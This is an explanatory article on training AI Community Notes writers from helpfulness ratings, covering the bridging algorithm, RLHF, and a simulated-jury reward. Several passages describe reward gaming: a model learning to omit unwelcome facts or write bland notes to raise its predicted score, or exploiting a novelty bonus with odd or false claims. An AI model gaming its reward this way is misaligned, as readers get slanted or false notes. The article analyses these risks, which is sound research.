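# Training note-writing language models on Community Notes helpfulness ratings

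## What are helpfulness ratings, and how do they become a score?

Community Notes lets users of a social media platform write short notes that add context to other people's posts, and rate notes written by others. Twitter, now X, launched it in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built their own versions. A note becomes visible to everyone only when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. This rule is meant to stop one political camp from publishing its own corrections just because it has more raters.

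Since September 2025, X has also let members of the public run AI note writers, which are language-model programs that propose notes. Human volunteers rate these notes in the same pool as everyone else's. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using the ratings to train the models that write the notes, which they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the note writer that X itself was running by June 2026. One of its models had gone through post-training (further training to change a general model's behavior on a particular task) on Community Notes data. What such a model learns depends on what a rating is and how the platform uses it.

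### One note, from proposal to status

Suppose a post shows a flooded airport runway and claims that last night's storm did it. A contributor (a user who has joined the program) recognises the photograph, finds that a news agency published it six years ago, and writes a two-sentence note saying so, with a link. New contributors start by rating other people's notes and may write their own only once their ratings have matched the crowd's eventual verdict often enough (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

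For now only other contributors can see the runway note. They can rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and can add reason tags from a fixed list, such as "Incorrect information" or "Argumentative or biased language". The tags are optional, but they record reasons that the rating alone doesn't. Two people may both choose Not Helpful, one because the source looks weak and the other because the post was obviously a joke and needed no note.

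Every note starts with the status Needs More Ratings. It can then move to Currently Rated Helpful, which makes it visible to all users directly beneath the post, or to Currently Rated Not Helpful. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that X had publicly displayed only 10% of them at some point.

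A note can fail simply because too few people rated it. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to reach Helpful status and about five to reach Not Helpful, according to Miller and colleagues. In June 2026, 54% of the notes in Needs More Ratings had fewer than ten. Some of those were on posts that hardly anyone saw. Contributors may have looked at others, thought little of them, and moved on without rating them, so a missing rating is hard to interpret.

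The status names include the word "Currently" because a note's status can change. The algorithm keeps rescoring a note as ratings arrive, and 30.2% of the displayed notes that Chuai and colleagues studied later lost Helpful status and disappeared. To make this less common, X waits at least 30 minutes before displaying any note that qualifies, while more ratings come in. A separate statistical model can extend the wait to as long as 180 minutes if it predicts that the note will lose its status. The main scoring formula still makes the final decision, and according to the Community Notes guide, the separate model can only delay a note.

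### The formula

The first version of the system counted votes. A note became Helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive and Not Helpful if at most 29% were, so a well-organised majority could get any note it liked marked Helpful. On 28 February 2022 the platform replaced this rule with the bridging algorithm, which *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes.

The algorithm turns each rating into a number: 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful, 0 for Not Helpful. It then tries to predict the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n*:

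$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The predicted rating is the sum of the global mean, the rater intercept, the note intercept, and the product of the rater factor and the note factor.

The global mean, μ, captures how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept, $i_u$, measures how lenient one person is. The rater factor, $f_u$, places that person's viewpoint on a line running from negative to positive, and the note factor, $f_n$, places the note on the same line. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note intercept, $i_n$, is the approval that remains after accounting for the global mean, the rater's leniency and viewpoint.

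The algorithm places raters on a scale using only their ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right. It starts with a large table of raters and notes, nearly all of it blank, and uses matrix factorization to search for the numbers, called factors, that best reproduce the ratings in the table. Two people who consistently approve and reject the same notes end up with similar factors. In a polarised country, the resulting scale may come close to political ideology, but Bertani and colleagues warn that it summarises rating behaviour and may also reflect other kinds of disagreement.

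The formula has only one such line, or factor. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it barely improved the predictions, cutting the error on held-out ratings from .076 to .073. They kept one, partly because their dataset was small, and expected to add more as the program grew. With a single factor, the formula has no separate term for disagreements that don't follow the main line, which could include a split between specialists and laypeople over a medical note.

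The reason the note intercept can serve as a score lies in how the algorithm chooses its numbers. It minimises the following quantity, in which *e* is the gap between an actual rating and the predicted one, and the sum runs over all observed ratings:

$$\sum e^2 \;+\; 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) \;+\; 0.03\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2)$$

The first part is the prediction error. The rest is a charge for using large numbers, and the rate for intercepts, 0.15, is five times the rate for factors, 0.03. Viewpoint is therefore the cheap explanation for a rating and intrinsic helpfulness the expensive one. The algorithm puts as much as it can down to people liking notes from their own side, and a note earns a high intercept only when that explanation runs out, because raters with quite different factors approved of it. (The same charges also shrink the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.)

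Researchers outside the company can recompute the scores because X publishes the code and the ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), for example, applies the official code to the program's whole history up to 5 May 2026 and uses the note intercept, also called the "helpfulness score", to measure how helpful each note was.

### Two notes with the same average

A small example shows how much the factors matter. Suppose twenty people rate each note, the global mean is 0.5, every rater has average leniency (a rater intercept of 0), and each rater's factor is either +1 or −1.

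| | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Average rating | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 19 Helpful | 1 Not Helpful | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Note B | 9 Helpful, 1 Somewhat Helpful | 9 Helpful, 1 Somewhat Helpful | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

Both notes average 0.95, and both would have sailed past the old 84% rule. But viewpoint accounts for note A completely. Give it a factor of 0.5 and the formula predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for raters at +1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the rater at −1, which is exactly what they did. Nothing remains for the intercept to explain. Note B had equal approval from the two sides, so a factor is no use in explaining it. The extra 0.45 above the global mean has to go into the intercept. (These figures leave out the charge for large numbers. With 20 ratings per note, including it moves them only in the third decimal place.)

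Note A's intercept would be low even without its one dissenter. If all 20 raters came from the +1 side and voted Helpful, any factor and intercept that sum to 0.5 would fit the ratings equally well, so the penalties would determine the split. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as large, the total penalty is smallest when the factor is about 0.42 and the intercept is only 0.08. With equal penalties, the intercept would be 0.25. So a note that one side unanimously rates Helpful still gets a low intercept, even if the other side has never seen it.

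On X, the algorithm estimates the values for raters and notes together from millions of ratings, and raters' factors are not all +1 or −1 as they are in this example. Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes with the highest and lowest intercepts tended to have factors near zero, as note B does.

### The thresholds and the rules around them

A note qualifies for Helpful status when its intercept reaches 0.40, a threshold that has not changed since 2022. The basic threshold for Not Helpful has changed. Wojcik and colleagues put it at −0.08, while *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives −0.05. Notes between the two thresholds stay in Needs More Ratings, so note B would appear under the post and note A would wait, possibly forever. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) states a basic rule that also limits a Helpful note's lean, requiring a factor between −0.5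 and 0.5.

X has added other rules to this core method. In a revision of its guide, Community Notes (2025) added a second way for a note to become Not Helpful, which does not use the intercept and is meant to catch notes that both sides dislike. The algorithm groups raters by the sign of their factor and averages each group's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is more favourable. The note becomes Not Helpful if each group has at least three raters, neither group's average is above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less.

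The reason tags also affect whether a note can reach Helpful status. For each note, the algorithm estimates which raters would be unlikely to tag it "Incorrect". If unexpectedly many of them use the tag, the note has to meet a higher threshold for Helpful status, and if the signal is strong enough, it cannot receive that status at all. This rule is the closest thing in the scoring to a test of accuracy.

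The platform also runs the same formula separately on different parts of the data. One run covers countries where the program is well established, another covers countries where it is newer, and others cover particular topics. A final step reconciles the results into a single status for each note.

The algorithm also excludes some raters. In the 2022 design, it fitted the formula once, gave each note a provisional status, and compared each rater's early ratings with those results. It then dropped raters who matched less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had done badly, and refitted the formula without them. These filters removed roughly half of all raters and half of all ratings. The matching test measured how well raters anticipated the group's eventual judgment, which could differ from how accurate they were.

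None of these steps checks whether a note is true. Scoring the runway note doesn't involve opening its link or comparing the photograph with the agency's archive. The algorithm estimates a demanding kind of agreement among raters, and even the "Incorrect" tag only records a rater's opinion. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged this when they introduced the system, writing that notes are "not guaranteed to meet a minimum bar of accuracy". In their survey of Twitter users, people who saw notes the algorithm had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim than people who saw the post alone. That is good evidence that the notes changed minds, but it doesn't show that they were accurate, because a sufficiently persuasive false note could have had the same effect.

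Accuracy can still affect a note's score, but only through the raters. If contributors on both sides follow the links and rate notes as helpful when the sources support them, accurate notes will get high intercepts.

### How a language model learns from human judgments

A note gets a helpfulness score only after volunteers have rated it, but a language model in training may produce hundreds of thousands of drafts, far more than volunteers could practically rate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback addresses this by using a modest number of human judgments to train a second model that predicts such judgments, then training the language model to write drafts that the second model scores highly.

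A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words (strictly, fragments of words) and picking one at random according to those probabilities, repeating this until the text is complete. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that some texts become more probable and others less. The method starts from a model that already writes fluently. Developers often first train it on examples that people have written for the purpose, so that it can do the task at least roughly.

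Developers first give the model a prompt, which for a note writer would be a post, and sample several responses for people to judge. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers four responses at a time and asked them to pick the best. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, had labelers rank four to nine responses.

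Developers next train a reward model, which is usually another language model altered to read a prompt and a response and output a single number. It learns to give higher numbers to the responses people preferred. In the common version, the difference between two responses' numbers corresponds to the probability that a judge would prefer one over the other. Equal scores predict an even split among judges, a lead of 1 point for response A corresponds to a 73% chance that a judge would pick it, and a lead of 3 points corresponds to 95%. Reward models are customarily trained on comparisons, but they can instead learn to predict grades where people rate texts one at a time, as Community Notes raters do.

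In the last step the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person reads these responses. The objective, in one line, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

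Here *x* is a prompt from the training set *D*, *y* is a response, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, and *r* is the score from the reward model. The expectation sign denotes an average over many prompts and responses.

The second term penalizes drift by comparing a response's probability under the trained model with its probability under the frozen copy. If training has made a response eight times as likely, the penalty is β ln 8, or about 2.1β, so the change is worthwhile only if the response brings at least that much extra reward. Averaged over the model's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

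Without such a penalty, the language model may start producing odd, repetitive text that happens to score well. The penalty also slows the model's move toward texts very different from those in the judgments used to train the reward model. The reward model's scores for such texts are guesses.

The smaller β is, the more strongly training favors responses with higher rewards. If two responses start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 2 points, and training fully optimizes the objective, then with β at 1 the higher-scoring response ends up about 7 times as likely as the other. With the same judges' preferences, it ends up about 55 times as likely with β at 0.5, and nearly 500 million times as likely with β at 0.1, so the model effectively never produces the other response.

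Ziegler and colleagues used the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for fairly small jobs. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make it continue a passage in a more cheerful or more descriptive style, while their summarisation experiments used 60,000. Three years later Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to following instructions in general. Labelers preferred the responses of their trained model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method soon became a normal part of building chatbots. The judgments in that study came from about 40 contractors whom OpenAI had screened and given written instructions, whereas the ratings that Chuai and colleagues analysed came from more than 583,000 people who chose which notes to rate.

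## How would the ratings be turned into a training reward?

Li and colleagues would keep the last step of this method, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely, but change the source of the score. In their proposal, reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), the reward for a draft is the note intercept it would probably earn if a wide mix of Community Notes raters judged it. They describe it in a few paragraphs of a longer research agenda and ran no experiment. Most of the parts already existed. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) had built a simulated jury of raters to choose among notes drafted by a language model. All four later co-wrote the RLCF proposal, which cites that jury as its template.

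### From a draft to a reward

The process starts with a model that predicts how one person would rate one note. In the version De and colleagues built, the inputs are an embedding of the post, an embedding of the note, and two numbers that describe the rater, called the rater factor and the rater intercept. Each embedding is a list of 512 numbers, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model outputs a probability for each possible rating, which can be Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful.

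They used 2.1 million public ratings of English-language notes, training on the older ones and testing on the newest. On the test ratings the model reached an AUC of 0.85. (AUC measures how reliably a model ranks true cases above false ones. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfection gets 1.)

The next step is to draw a random jury from the people who rate notes, predict each juror's rating of the draft, and fit the bridging formula to the predictions. The jurors' factors and intercepts are already known, so only the draft's factor and intercept need to be estimated, using ordinary least squares. The draft's intercept is the reward. In training, the note writer would draft several notes on the same post, each draft would be scored this way without any volunteer reading it, and the algorithm would shift probability toward the drafts that scored higher.

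The rating model produces probabilities, but the formula needs ratings. If the program always takes the most likely rating, it records Helpful for every juror with a 60% chance of choosing Helpful. Scores computed this way differed from the notes' real scores by 0.16 on average. When De and colleagues instead drew each rating at random according to its probability, the average error fell to 0.09. An error of 0.09 is still a fifth of the distance between the Not Helpful threshold of −0.05 and the Helpful threshold of 0.40.

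Li and colleagues don't specify the reward for writing nothing, which is the right response to a post that isn't misleading. An empty draft has no intercept to use as the reward. If the reward were 0, training would favor writing any note with an expected intercept even slightly above 0, including many that would never appear under a post. If it were 0.40, the display threshold, training would favor writing only when the expected intercept reached that threshold.

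### Two drafts on one post

Suppose people are using the flooded runway photo from earlier to argue about climate policy. Draft A reads: "False. This photo is six years old. Alarmists keep recycling old floods to scare you." Draft B reads: "This photo shows flooding six years ago, not last night. A news agency published it at the time." Both drafts include the same link.

The jury has 100 simulated raters of four types, all of average leniency. Most of them are on the positive side of the scale. The global mean is 0.4, so a note that everyone rates Helpful would get an intercept of 0.6, roughly the ceiling De and colleagues found in practice. The middle rows of the table show each type's expected rating.

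| Rater factor | Jurors | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| −0.5 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| +0.5 | 25 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| +1 | 60 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Average over the jury | | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Note factor | | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| **Reward (note intercept)** | | **0.26** | **0.42** |

An expected rating of 0.96 could come from a 94% chance of Helpful, 4% of Somewhat Helpful and 2% of Not Helpful, since 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.96.

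Draft A has the higher average, but much of it comes from the jury's lean. Its factor of 0.30 adds 0.30 to the rating from jurors at +1, and the global mean adds another 0.40, which leaves 0.26. Draft B's average depends very little on viewpoint, and the same subtraction leaves 0.42, enough for Helpful status. If the two drafts start out equally likely and the drift penalty β is 0.05, fully optimized training would make draft B about 25 times as likely as draft A.

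The reward equals the approval that the formula predicts from a rater in the middle, at factor 0, minus the global mean. Suppose draft C got expected ratings of 0.64, 0.73, 0.91 and 1.00 from the same four types, in order. Its intercept would also be 0.42, so training would reward it as much as draft B, even though the raters at −1 like it far less. Higher approval on one side can make up for lower approval on the other, as long as approval in the middle stays high. The rule that a Helpful note's factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 wouldn't exclude draft C either, because its factor is only 0.18.

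If the jury had equal numbers of each type, the intercept would be the average rating minus 0.4, so at this stage the bridging formula mainly corrects for an unbalanced jury. Protecting the least satisfied group would require a different rule.

### Why predict individual ratings?

A reward model could learn to predict a note's intercept directly from its text, without a jury. Li and colleagues prefer to use the jury. They don't argue the point at length, but there are good reasons for it.

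The most obvious advantage of predicting ratings rather than intercepts is the amount of data. De and colleagues report that the program had collected about 1.28 million notes and 78.8 million ratings by October 2024. A model that predicts ratings therefore gets about 60 training examples per note on average, instead of one, and each example also includes information about who liked what.

Separating the ratings from the scoring also lets either change without the other. De and colleagues suggest a more polarized jury for especially sensitive political posts. That change would not require retraining the rating model, nor would a new threshold or a new way of combining the votes. When a draft scores badly, the predicted ratings also show which raters are predicted to find it unhelpful.

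The simulated jurors aren't independent, because one neural network produces every vote. If it overestimates how much people like official-looking links, all the votes will share that error, and a larger jury won't average it away. The jurors also differ only in their factor and leniency, so a doctor and a layperson with the same values for both are treated as the same juror, even when the note is about vaccines.

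The usual method of training on human feedback instead uses all the paid labelers' comparisons to train one reward model, which predicts what a typical labeler would pick. In the runway example, 60 jurors would choose draft A, 15 would choose draft B and 25 would have no preference. A reward model trained on those choices would favor draft A and would capture only that the 15 sometimes disagree with everyone else.

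Comparisons have an advantage over ratings because the same person judges both responses to the same prompt, so a strict labeler or a dull prompt affects both equally. With ratings, the formula has to estimate each person's strictness and subtract it. But a rating indicates whether a note is good enough to publish, while a comparison only picks the better of two notes that might both be poor.

### Simpler rewards, and richer ones

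Final status already reflects the special rules about tags and lean that a simulated intercept leaves out. But as a yes/no reward, it would give drafts with intercepts of 0.39 and 0.05 the same reward of zero. If a model's early drafts all fell in that range, the reward would not indicate which ones were closer to succeeding.

Predicting the probability of Helpful status would soften this. X already has a model that does so, the Helpfulness Rejector, though Miller and colleagues describe it as a filter on finished drafts and not as a reward. It is a version of Grok, the company's language model, post-trained on Community Notes data. The system samples it five times per draft and sets a lower threshold for posts where users have shown more demand for a note. Status also depends on the size of a post's audience, so X uses a separate model to predict which posts are likely to get a Helpful note.

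Using the score a note actually received avoids prediction errors, but a new draft has no score until it has been posted and users have had time to rate it. X's most successful AI note writers can submit at most 500 notes a day, so collecting scores for 100,000 drafts would take 200 days.

Real scores also reflect things other than the text. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. The formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero. On X's scores the two groups were about level, at 0.25 for the AI notes and 0.24 for the human ones. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people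 who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. A model trained on the raw scores would have been penalized for being late, regardless of how it wrote. A simulated jury of fixed size removes this problem.

Reason tags, such as "Sources do not support note", would add the reasons for a rating. X has already trained a small language model, ClaimOpinion, to predict both these tags and a note's final status. Its score reflects whether a note addresses the post's claims and avoids opinion. X's own note writer drafts up to three notes with each of its two writing models and keeps each model's highest-scoring draft according to ClaimOpinion, which is best-of-n selection with n = 3. New AI writers have to pass a test based on the same score before volunteers see their notes.

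A reward built on tags could give extra weight to tags about sources and errors. But tags are optional, so a missing "Incorrect information" tag may mean that the note was correct, that nobody checked it, or that the rater was in a hurry.

Li and colleagues would also like raters to comment in their own words. In their example, a rater says that a note fits their personal experience but thinks one of its statistics is out of date. That comment shows exactly what to fix, which no rating or tag can do. A note writer could use it to revise the note immediately, and developers could save it for training. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, though, so another model would have to turn the comment into a score, and that model would add its own errors.

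### Bland notes and the novelty bonus

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximize the predicted intercept would quickly find a "safe, bland optimum". They give no experiment to support this, but it is plausible. A sharp phrase or an unwelcome fact may please one group and annoy another, and annoying raters near the middle lowers the intercept. Leaving out the phrase or fact rarely annoys anyone. Reinforcement learning then concentrates probability on whatever scores best, so small preferences for inoffensive wording can add up until the notes all sound alike.

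The program asks for fact-checks in neutral language, and few readers would miss the jab at "alarmists" in draft A. Li and colleagues do worry about a sterile information environment in which polished AI notes crowd out more expressive human ones. The problem is more serious when training affects a note's content. For example, a note that corrects a misleading crime statistic might need to mention a second figure that one side dislikes. If omitting that figure raises the predicted intercept, training will teach the model to omit it.

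Their remedy is to reward some experimentation as well. A draft could earn extra for being stylistically unusual, or for exploring a different framing or line of research, with human-written notes as examples to learn from. They give no formula. The simplest would be

$$R = \hat{i}_n + \lambda \cdot \text{novelty}$$

where $\hat{i}_n$ is the predicted intercept and λ sets how much novelty is worth. Novelty might be the distance between a draft's embedding and those of recent notes, scaled from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.2, an unusual draft with a predicted intercept of 0.36 and novelty of 0.5 would earn 0.46, and would beat draft B's 0.42 if draft B were entirely conventional.

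It is hard to say whether this would work. Distance from other notes is a crude measure of a good idea, and a model could increase it by writing odd notes or making unusual false claims. The bonus also encourages notes unlike those the rating model has learned from, where its predictions are least reliable. Only real raters could settle whether an experiment had succeeded, so volunteers would have to rate the novel drafts, and the rating model would have to be trained on their ratings. Otherwise, the bonus would make the notes more varied without showing which new kinds people value.

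The penalty for drifting from the starting model also preserves some variety, but it does so by limiting how much the model can change. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a preference reward could over-optimize the reward and leave a model unusable, and that its experiments needed a different penalty for each setting to prevent this. Because a strong penalty keeps a note writer close to the way it originally wrote, it would partly counteract the novelty bonus, which would reward new ways of writing.

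### Writing for a divided group

The method of predicting each person's approval and then combining the predictions predates Community Notes' AI writers. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used it in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, on political questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. Small groups of people in the UK (3,211 in total) wrote down their opinions. A 70-billion-parameter language model then drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and each member rated them for agreement and quality.

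Their reward model took in one person's written opinion and one statement, and predicted how much that person would agree. To choose a statement for a group, the system drafted 16, predicted every member's agreement with each, and combined the predictions into one score. They tried several rules for combining them. The utilitarian rule takes the average, while the Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, takes the score of the least satisfied member. (On the four rater types above, the Rawlsian rule would prefer draft B to draft C, because its lowest rating is 0.80 and not 0.64.)

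They fine-tuned the writing model on statements that people had rated highly for quality, without using reinforcement learning, and sought agreement only when selecting among 16 drafts. Participants preferred the resulting statements to those from the same model with only a prompt more than 70% of the time. They preferred their favorite AI statement to their favorite opinion from another group member 65% of the time. On questions that had split the group, 40.8% of rounds produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

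Two of their other results bear on RLCF. Choosing statements by the group's average or by its least satisfied member made no reliable difference to how people rated them, so drafts like C may be rarer than the arithmetic suggests, at least among 16 drafts from a model that already writes well. They also, in effect, tested for blandness by secretly leaving some members' opinions out of the prompt. Those members agreed less with the resulting statement, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. A merely inoffensive statement should have pleased everyone equally. This is some evidence against the bland optimum, but picking the best of 16 drafts applies much less optimization pressure than thousands of training steps.

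Many of the same people then built the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) and tested with 5,734 people. It drafts and predicts in much the same way, but it turns each person's predicted agreement into a ranking and holds a simulated ranked-choice election. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, explains that it uses rankings because averaging scores assumes that the strength of different people's approval can be compared directly, and lets people gain influence by exaggerating. Community Notes partly addresses these problems by offering only three ratings and subtracting each rater's leniency.

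In the main comparison, one member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and received training and a generous bonus for statements the group preferred. The groups favored the machine's statements 56% of the time. Those statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. The mediators weren't professionals, so a skilled one might have done better.

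When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn, the simulated election appeared to contribute most to the groups' approval, according to the later essay. In the earlier system, however, Bakker and colleagues found that fine-tuning on good examples helped about three times as much as selection did. The value of a simulated panel probably depends on how good the drafts already are and how accurately the panel votes.

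The Habermas Machine also provides some of the best evidence for written critiques. Participants criticized the winning statement, the machine revised it, and people preferred the revision in 64% to 68% of cases across three sets of groups. To check whether people just preferred the later statement, Tessler and colleagues had new groups compare a revision that used the critiques with one made without them, and the groups ranked the first higher. The critiques also gave dissenters more influence. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, but 0.36 in the revision.

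Both systems wrote about policy questions, where the main goal is a statement that everyone endorses. But a note about a runway photograph can be wrong even if everyone endorses it. Neither system checked facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions could produce an ill-informed statement.

### Choosing notes with a simulated jury

*Supernotes* applied the approach to fact-checking. For each post, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 100 candidate notes that combined information from notes volunteers had already proposed. The prompt included the reason tags on those notes. De and colleagues list the tags among the parts that helped most. The system dropped candidates that added new links, ran too long, or were flagged as argumentative or speculative in a separate check by the same model. The simulated jury scored the rest, and the system selected the note with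 the highest intercept.

To provide a training reward, the jury most needs to tell better notes from worse ones on the same post. De and colleagues tested this on 2,000 existing notes. The jury picked the note with the highest real score 70% of the time, almost twice as often as guessing would. Its accuracy was 76% when there were two notes to choose from and 49% when there were four or more. The comparisons in reinforcement learning would be harder, because one model's drafts for the same post are likely to resemble each other more than notes by different people do.

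De and colleagues then asked 42 Americans, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare the winning notes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. The participants chose the AI-written note 75.2% of the time. Some of that advantage came from the language model's ability to combine sources and write clearly, so a second experiment isolated the jury's effect by comparing its choice with a random note from the same 100 candidates. The jury's choice won 61.5% of the time, with a margin of error from 57% to 66%. The jury clearly helped, but most of the improvement over human notes may have come from the drafting.

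De and colleagues included a post only if the jury predicted an intercept above 0.40 for its AI-written note, so all of these notes should have qualified for display. When they computed the intercepts from the participants' actual ratings, the average was 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the best existing notes. Part of the drop below 0.40 may come from the formula's pull toward zero, since each note had only about five ratings. Paid participants may also rate differently from volunteers. But choosing the highest of many predicted scores also favors notes that the jury happens to overrate, and training would favor such notes much more strongly than a single choice among 100 candidates does.

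### Training on the score

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a study of training a note writer by reinforcement learning on a predicted bridging score. Miller and colleagues report that X post-trained a note-writing version of Grok on what people had found helpful, but they don't say which training algorithm or reward X used.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term RLCF differently, for a system that learns from citations. They made about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained a model to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The larger of their two main versions improved from 69.7% to 82.7% accuracy. That model then judged a second model's research ideas in a round-robin tournament, and each idea's reward was the share of its matches that it won. This is a full loop of reinforcement learning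 on community feedback, but a citation counts the same whoever makes it, so an idea that one school of researchers loves and another rejects can still rank first.

*LLUMI* (2026) trains a writing assistant for mental health support on Reddit votes, also without a bridging step. It scores each comment by upvotes minus downvotes, so a comment with 100 upvotes and 40 downvotes counts the same as one with 60 upvotes and none. The training data don't record who objected. From each discussion, it takes comments with very high and very low scores and trains the model to prefer the former using direct preference optimization, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. The dataset has only 4,390 pairs, while Community Notes has millions of public ratings.

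## How reliable are the ratings as training data?

In January 2025, the public files held 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). That is about 69 ratings per note, but they are spread very unevenly, and 88% of the notes still had the status Needs More Ratings. Even as a measure of helpfulness rather than truth, the ratings can be misleading training data. A simulated jury, like the one proposed for RLCF, avoids some of these problems but inherits others.

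### Few ratings, and scores pulled toward zero

If 84% of all contributors would find a note helpful and five contributors rate it, there is an 18% chance that at least two of them will call it Not Helpful. More than half of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, so for many notes the ratings are weak evidence of how a larger group would have responded.

A second problem is that the scoring formula penalizes large intercepts, and the penalty is much heavier in production than it looks in the formula. According to Selvam and colleagues, X multiplies each note's penalty by the average number of ratings per note across the dataset. With their totals, that average is 68.6, which raises the weight on the squared intercept from 0.15 to about 10.3.

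If a note's raters are evenly balanced around a factor of zero, its score is then

$$i_n = \frac{\sum (r_{un} - \mu - i_u)}{N + 10.3}$$

where *N* is the number of ratings. This is a simple case of ridge regression, which fits a line to data while penalizing large coefficients. The penalty has the same effect as adding 10.3 imaginary ratings that are exactly neutral.

Selvam and colleagues put both the global mean and the average rater intercept at 0.17. A Helpful rating from an average rater therefore counts as 1 − 0.34 = 0.66, and a Not Helpful rating counts as −0.34. If 84% of ratings are Helpful and the rest Not Helpful, the average is 0.50. The score depends on how many people have rated the note:

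| Ratings | Average adjusted rating | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 22 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The rows for 22 and 51 ratings use the median rating counts for AI and human notes in Li and Bakker's field trial. With the same approval rate, only one of the two notes would appear under the post. Note B in the earlier example had 20 ratings and an intercept of 0.45 before any penalty. The production penalty would lower its score to about 0.30, too low for Helpful status.

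This caution makes sense for the platform because it stops a handful of early fans from publishing a note. But as a training label, the score mixes how much people liked a note with how many people saw it. A reward model trained on these scores could learn to score notes higher just because their subjects are widely discussed. This would do less damage when comparing several drafts on one post, which all share that post's popularity, than when deciding whether a post is worth a note.

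A developer could undo the shrinkage by multiplying each score by (*N* + 10.3)/*N*, but this would also magnify the noise. With five ratings, the corrected score of the note above would typically be off by about 0.16. Training on individual ratings works better, because each rating counts as one example however few others the note received. The simulated jury is trained this way, and it always has the same number of jurors.

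Simulations suggest that X's algorithm misses many more helpful notes when ratings are sparse. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* ran the open-source algorithm on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness was known. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the notes that deserved publication. With 20,000 notes and ratings distributed as unevenly as on X, it missed roughly 40% or more in most settings. Other settings also changed between the two tests, so sparsity may not explain the whole difference. Many of the mistakes were near misses. Without hostile raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have been published. Such errors would distort a reward based on Helpful status more than one based on the score, because a small error near the threshold flips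 the status.

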